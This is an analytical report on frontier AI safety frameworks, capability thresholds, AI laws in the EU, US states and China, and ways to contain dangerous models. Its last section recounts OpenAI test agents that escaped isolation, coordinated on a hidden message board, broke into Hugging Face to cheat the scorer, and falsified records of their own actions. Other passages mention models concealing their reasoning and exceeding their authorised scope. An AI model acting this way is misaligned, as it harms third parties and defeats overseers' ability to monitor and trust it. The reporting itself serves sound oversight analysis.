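The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. It sets "critical capability levels" for abilities such as hacking, helping with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automating AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe before launching it externally.

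### How early the alarm should sound

A company that sets its threshold exactly at the dangerous level will find out too late that a model has reached it. The threshold should be lower, to allow for growth in the ability before the next test and for the elicitation gap, which is how much more a skilled user could get from the model than the testers did. If the ability doubles every d months, the next test is t months away, and skilled users get e times as much from the model as the testers, the threshold should be the dangerous level divided by (e × 2^(t/d)).

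The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that skilled attackers can get it to complete tasks twice as long as the testers can.

| Time until the next test | Ability doubles every | Growth before the next test | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.7-fold | 12 hours |
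| 6 months | 4 months | 2.8-fold | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.8-fold | 7 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | 8-fold | 2.5 hours |

Time spent building safeguards has the same effect as extra time before the next test, so a company that needs three months to build them should add three months to t, the time until the next test. When progress speeds up, the company has to test more often or lower the alarm level. OpenAI's framework commits OpenAI to allow for the elicitation gap, but leaves the size of the allowance to judgement.

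### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had first treated a model as High in hacking only that February. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the Astra finding and a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

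According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the incident, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level, and released it two days later. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

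Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and built stronger safeguards before release, which is roughly what the framework was for. But it continued smaller-scale work after the two-week pause, and it restarted its largest run four days before it formally designated Astra Critical. In 2025 it had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Constantin reports that it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. It therefore seems to have been working out what a Critical model required while deciding whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

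*Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. Other filters back up those refusals, so 8.5% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. But the framework did not define "good enough" in numbers, so an outsider could not have used it to judge whether 91.5% was a pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected that the framework specified no level of assurance and so was not much of a commitment.

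### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to apply, because it partly concerns the pace of a whole company's work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, sets out the current definition. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it makes, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. For the second test, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

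In August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the risk report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that the company appeared to have crossed it already.

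No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The margin of error in METR's October estimate was far wider than that 0.03 gap, so a company with a threshold at 2 needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. If Anthropic had applied the same standard, it would probably have treated the threshold as met by July.

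On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner quotes the filing, Anthropic based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and a safety margin requires acting on expected progress. However, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted the relevant forecasts from METR's public report.

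Anthropic's policy already contained plans for this point. The company intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or models. It also plans to check its models' alignment more thoroughly. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met at least one of its goals in October, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system was meant to match or beat all the outsiders who compete for the company's rewards, though Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

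None of these plans is a commitment to halt. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, although an if-then commitment is meant to settle most of the implications beforehand.

### Stops that no threshold required

Some of the most costly decisions of 2026 fell outside the if-then scheme, including Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI paused training again after another incident, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a fault in behaviour, whereas the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks all concern ability. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI later attributed the decision to needing more time to meet its safety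 standards. It has since released GPT-6.2.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes further delays that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay let it move staff to security work, and they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

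Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This makes little difference when generations are months apart, but it sets an upper limit of 26 generations a year if AI begins to build its successors quickly. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, which would lower the limit to between four and six.

He still opposes a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Anthropic would again make that decision itself.

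### Do companies move the line?

Critics say companies change their thresholds when they become inconvenient. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accuses Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. In an earlier post, Zvi complains more broadly that Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at any time, so "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment".

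There is good evidence that companies change their danger thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 threshold of automating an entry-level researcher is much lower than replacing its entire research staff. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list changes since the previous report to its thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Competition gives companies a reason to make such changes. OpenAI has acknowledged that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

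But a company can revise a threshold without retreating from safety. Companies wrote their first thresholds with little idea of what dangerous models would look like, and Anthropic's test of overall pace can detect AI that speeds up research without replacing anyone. Outsiders should be most suspicious when a company loosens a threshold that one of its models is approaching. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including the delay of Mythos. These choices show that the company sometimes accepts losses for safety, but it was not bound to make most of them, and Calvin was complaining about the loss of a binding promise.

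The frameworks did influence decisions. OpenAI cited its finding about Astra as a reason for slowing down, and paid for monitoring that it might otherwise have put off. The Hugging Face incident happened at almost the same time, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to the threshold alone.

Thresholds for specific abilities also give no protection against abilities nobody has thought of. Under OpenAI's rules, an ability can become a tracked category only if the company can measure it and identify a path from it to severe harm. An unforeseen ability would fail both tests at first. OpenAI keeps a second list of less understood abilities, such as a model copying itself or resisting shutdown, but somebody had to think of those too. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress partly addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on naming an ability. If progress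 doubles in speed, unfamiliar abilities will probably arrive sooner too.

### Safety cases

A company can also reverse the burden of proof by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that continuing is safe enough. Under an if-then commitment, it continues unless a test reveals danger. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards full safety cases as an aspiration because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from there to public release.

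Anthropic's risk reports already resemble safety cases. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview separates the chance that the model would attempt something harmful from the chance that the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic rated the overall risk in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with more capable models.

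Emergent abilities are a particular problem for arguments that rely on evidence from earlier models, because that evidence is least useful for the models that differ most from them. Part of Anthropic's case was that earlier models had shown no dangerous hidden goals and that Mythos Preview came from a similar process. The company gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Its August report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

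Monitoring, the other half of the argument, often relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Business Standard, citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, writes that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. If this is true, a company would have to rebuild this part of its safety case before relying on it for those models.

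### Evaluators inside the company

A company that writes its own safety case is also the one judging it unless outsiders can see the evidence. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report showed how much an outside reader can find. In September, Amodei proposed that companies go further and admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has also committed to admitting them. Their work is separate from METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic.

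An embedded evaluator could see a problem much sooner than a visiting reviewer. METR reviewed Anthropic's position as of 15 July but published its review nearly four months after that date. An evaluator who attended meetings and read internal test results could have raised any problem in July.

So far, evaluators' access seems to fall short of what was promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi reports that the companies are giving evaluators less than fully employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property, a concern that also led Anthropic to redact parts of METR's report. Even full access would not let evaluators stop a training run. They can warn the company's leaders and, where their agreement permits, the public, but the leaders decide whether to continue.

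## What does the law require before harm occurs?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, so governments have begun to put some of the same promises into law. By December 2026, the European Union, California and China had rules in force that apply to at least some frontier models before they do harm. New York's rules were due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois had adopted a law that requires yearly audits from 2028. Most of these laws require companies to plan for dangers, disclose the plan and report accidents. Fewer give an authority the power to stop a model, which matters most when the model turns out to have an ability that nobody had listed.

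### Training compute as a trigger

Legislators want to regulate the few companies at the frontier without burdening every start-up, so they need a measure they can use before a model is finished. Most choose training compute. For a standard language model, this is roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold. California's is ten times as high. Developers have to budget for this much computing power in advance, hobbyists cannot afford it, and using more of it generally lowers a model's loss.

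Compute is a much poorer guide to any particular danger, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute required halves every eight months, the amount needed for an ability that first appears at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls below California's threshold after eight months and below the European one in just under three years.

Compute thresholds also miss many capability gains after training. California's threshold includes the compute that a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute that users spend on running the model. Thresholds apply to each model separately, so ten specialised models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would all stay under the European threshold, even if someone combined them into a system that had taken almost 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

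A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but also many harmless models, so most laws add other tests. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A failed Utah bill, HB 286, used the same two figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The revenue test spares small companies, but a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a frontier model without meeting it. A test based on research spending would catch that laboratory, and a statement released by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office praises the federal FRONTIER Act for using one.

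In their 2025 California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining several measures, including benchmark results, the number of commercial users and the level of risk, according to a summary in the National Law Review. These measures are more closely related to the harm a model could do than compute is, but they are available only after someone tests or releases the model. Exceeding a compute threshold is a sensible reason to examine a model early, but falling below it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

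### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model's training compute has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, its autonomy, the tools it can use or its reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having wide reach. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed.

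The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Under the Code, developers must look for a range of risks and always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers do most of this work themselves, but they should generally bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

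The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model.

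None of these powers depends on a list of abilities. The Act defines systemic risk to include actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole, so the Commission could act on an ability that nobody had thought of. On paper, this is the best protection against unforeseen kinds of ability in any of the laws described here. However, somebody must find the ability before the Commission can act on it, and the Commission has had these powers for only a few months.

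The Act is also weaker on models that companies do not release. One of its recitals exempts a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to design its successors could try to claim this exemption.

### California's "trust but verify"

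In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could curtail innovation. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a less strict compromise that relies on transparency.

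The design is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because the disclosures give legislators evidence for later rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its many co-authors, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The Carnegie report does list gaps in the law, including a need for stronger independent assessment.

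California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's law.

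The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers an unfamiliar ability if it leads to harm in one of these ways, and evading control is a broad category. It would not cover the slow erosion of a society's resilience that Kasirzadeh describes, because that is not a single incident.

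If a company breaks the law or its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can't order it to withdraw a model, whatever abilities the model turns out to have.

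Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most categories of incident apply only after death, injury or catastrophic harm has occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation want a lower reporting threshold, so that the law covers attacks like the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Those attacks were among the clearest warnings of the year, and the law should have required companies to report them because it is meant to generate evidence.

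Two further laws that Newsom signed in 2026 are meant to strengthen checks on AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to hire a verification organisation or an auditor, as Jefferson Public Radio notes. California therefore has no general requirement for companies to submit to independent verification.

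### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but is stricter in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, with the power to question them and publish reports. However, the main sanction for a company with a newly dangerous model is still a fine for breaking the disclosure rules.

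Illinois' SB 315 follows the same general model but adds a requirement that California lacks: from 2028, large developers will need an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to *United States*, an overview of the new requirements by Tam, a lawyer. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company could pass with a dangerous model if its framework never mentioned the ability that makes the model dangerous. Yearly audits are also infrequent for an industry that replaces its models within months.

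### Washington's voluntary accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump later set up the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors but has added no legal penalty.

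An executive order of 2 June takes the same approach to testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. These controls did not depend on a list of abilities, so officials could act quickly. But export-control law is a poor substitute for a safety law because its purpose is to control who receives a technology.

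### China

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply when a company offers a service to the public. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The assessment deals largely with illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination, and privacy.

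Once an AI service is public, Chinese officials have wide discretion to inspect it, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, order corrections, and suspend it. They could probably use these powers against an unexpected ability even if no rule mentioned it. But the measures that grant these powers exclude research and development that does not serve the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory. A separate government-backed framework, revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance, and China has little binding law specifically on frontier risk.

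### California's plan for 2027

After the summer's break-ins, Newsom asked state agencies and four outside experts to recommend stronger measures. He published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its recommendations would restore much of what he had vetoed two years earlier.

The state would set binding minimum standards instead of letting each company write its own. Licensed verifiers would test models throughout training and use, and the state could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. CalMatters quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report therefore suggests that the state might assign the evaluators, so that they would not lose business by being strict.

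Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that they would have to report an imminent catastrophe within 24 hours. If a company failed to contain such a danger, the state could order it to shut the model down, and the order would stand while the company appealed. The article describes a complete shutdown as a last resort, and one might not work in practice. But because the power would depend on how serious the danger was, it could cover a capability that nobody had listed.

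The most unusual proposal addresses recursive self-improvement by requiring companies to report how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Wiblin supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but points out that the law would have to define AI research so that companies could not evade the cap by relabelling it. Like compute thresholds, the cap would become less effective as efficiency improved. If AI researchers got twice as much done with each chip after a year, a company at the limit could do twice as much research without exceeding it.

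None of this was law in early December. The legislature was due to return on the 7th, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to work with it. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but not the cap. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, though the legislature could make it effective at once with a two-thirds majority. A law passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies might sue, claiming that the law violated free speech or due process, or that it regulated conduct outside California.

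### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills would go further than any state law in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and the table adds Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
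| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release | Announced in the Senate |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards | Revision announced; July version in committee |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Make release depend on the agency's recommendations | In committee |

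The American AI Security Act is the most closely tied to a list of specific threats. Its reviewers would check whether a model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if they missed the deadline. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If reviewers discovered an unfamiliar ability on day 55, they would have only five days to understand it.

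The SAFE AI Act deals better with abilities nobody has named. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December.

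Its main weakness is that most of its provisions would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. An ability that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

The original FRONTIER Act reached two House committees in July, and LegiScan lists no later action. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, but that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill with Lori Trahan, had not signed on. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

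Democrats will then control both houses, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Narrower measures are more likely to pass, such as whistleblower protections or safety provisions attached to a defence bill that the president is reluctant to veto.

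### Patchwork and cost

The technology industry mainly objects that companies would face different rules in every state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that this is especially costly for small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. The association's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

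The figure is also weak evidence about frontier safety. It covers state AI laws of all kinds, of which states enacted 131 in 2025 alone. The frontier laws, by contrast, spare small developers and closely resemble one another. A company that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Schruers's best example of a real conflict has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Some laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the data needed to do so. The complaint would be stronger if states began to set incompatible technical standards, as California's plan could lead them to do.

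Congress could override state law, which is known as preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, could have overridden all three state frontier laws. More than 200 state lawmakers objected to its three-year freeze on state rules. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said of a similar federal proposal that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

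As a compromise, Trahan's revision would set minimum federal requirements and let more protective state laws stand. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective, and the industry would not get the single set of rules it wants.

### Opposition from the White House

The administration has tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and the bill died there after passing a House committee without dissent.

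The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. That is generally right, because preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule made under one. But federal pressure can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California is harder to pressure, because the leading developers already work there and could not easily move their researchers within a few months.

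### Acting on thin evidence

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 reflected one side of the evidence dilemma, the worry about writing strict rules too early. That worry was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had much experience of dangerous models, and it still applies to detailed technical standards. It applies much less to incident reports and outside testing, which produce the missing evidence and cost little compared with training a frontier model.

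Emergency powers need a different defence, because an official who uses them may stop a harmless model. The case for them is strongest when the order is temporary, the company can appeal, and the law states in advance what would justify an order. California's proposal includes a right to appeal but largely leaves the other two conditions to whoever drafts the bill.

Other critics think all of these proposals are too weak. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models. Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would not depend on anyone identifying a particular dangerous ability in time. But it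 would still need a legal test for when a model under development is about to become superintelligent, which neither compute thresholds nor existing evaluations can provide.

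## Can a dangerous capability be contained once it exists?

A government can order a company to shut down a model, but the order works only if someone can still carry it out. That depends on who has copies, how soon anyone notices the danger, and what the model has done in the meantime. Developers try to contain a dangerous ability by training the model to refuse, filtering requests, vetting users, securing the weights, monitoring the model's behaviour and, as a last resort, shutting it down. Several of these measures failed at leading AI companies in 2026, and the companies' own reports are the best evidence of what each measure can do.

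### Refusals, filters and vetted users

Refusal training and the separate filters that screen requests both depend on the developer controlling the copy that people use. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a small team with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away, and that people without the weights can often get past them with jailbreaks. Anyone running their own copy can also leave out the filters. Some developers never add safeguards. The French company Mistral, for example, released some weights without them so that users could test and refine their own.

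Filters can also block defenders, because an investigator's request may look like an attacker's. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' filters rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, so attackers can keep using it, but defenders can also rely on it in an emergency.

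Vetting addresses this problem by giving selected users fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. The developer must know who its users are, and every user must keep their login secret. If each of 200 organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking its access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. The developer can cancel a leaked login once it finds out, so a leak is usually reversible. But a hospital or utility that was not selected gets no help from the model, however well the vetting works.

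### Guarding the weights

A company must protect its models' weights from theft by outside hackers, dishonest staff and the models themselves. Sharing the weights even with a limited group is risky. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

The size of a large model's file helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days if the network capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, which would give defenders much more time to notice. The cap does nothing against an employee who carries out a disk, and an intruder with enough control of the network might remove the cap.

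OpenAI had a warning about this in July, when its own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It has since tightened access to its model weights.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

Monitoring requires somebody to watch the right activity, recognise a problem and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI had most of the necessary information before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but did not put it together in time.

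In early July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly aimed to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat. Many had received tasks they could not complete honestly.

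From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and staff closed the entry route, removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. They disclosed the incident on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The attack may also have ended partly by chance. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July.

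OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, after its agents had turned to the company's own network, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. There had been several earlier warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the internal service they were using to communicate.

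OpenAI then rebuilt the service, closed the known routes to higher access and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. The leaders handling the repairs had not understood the significance of the first board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

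OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would catch future incidents, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

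OpenAI also tested the software and instructions that normally accompany ChatGPT, which it had left out to measure the models' full ability. Adding them could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and they would probably have achieved much less. However, a single agent had started the main message board. OpenAI could also have removed part of the cause by checking its tasks. The 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

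Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas the test on 27 June continued by default.

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the independent investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators also delegated much of their reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. But they had the messages themselves and more than a thousand full transcripts, so the overall scale of the incident is well established.

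### Breaches that the victims missed

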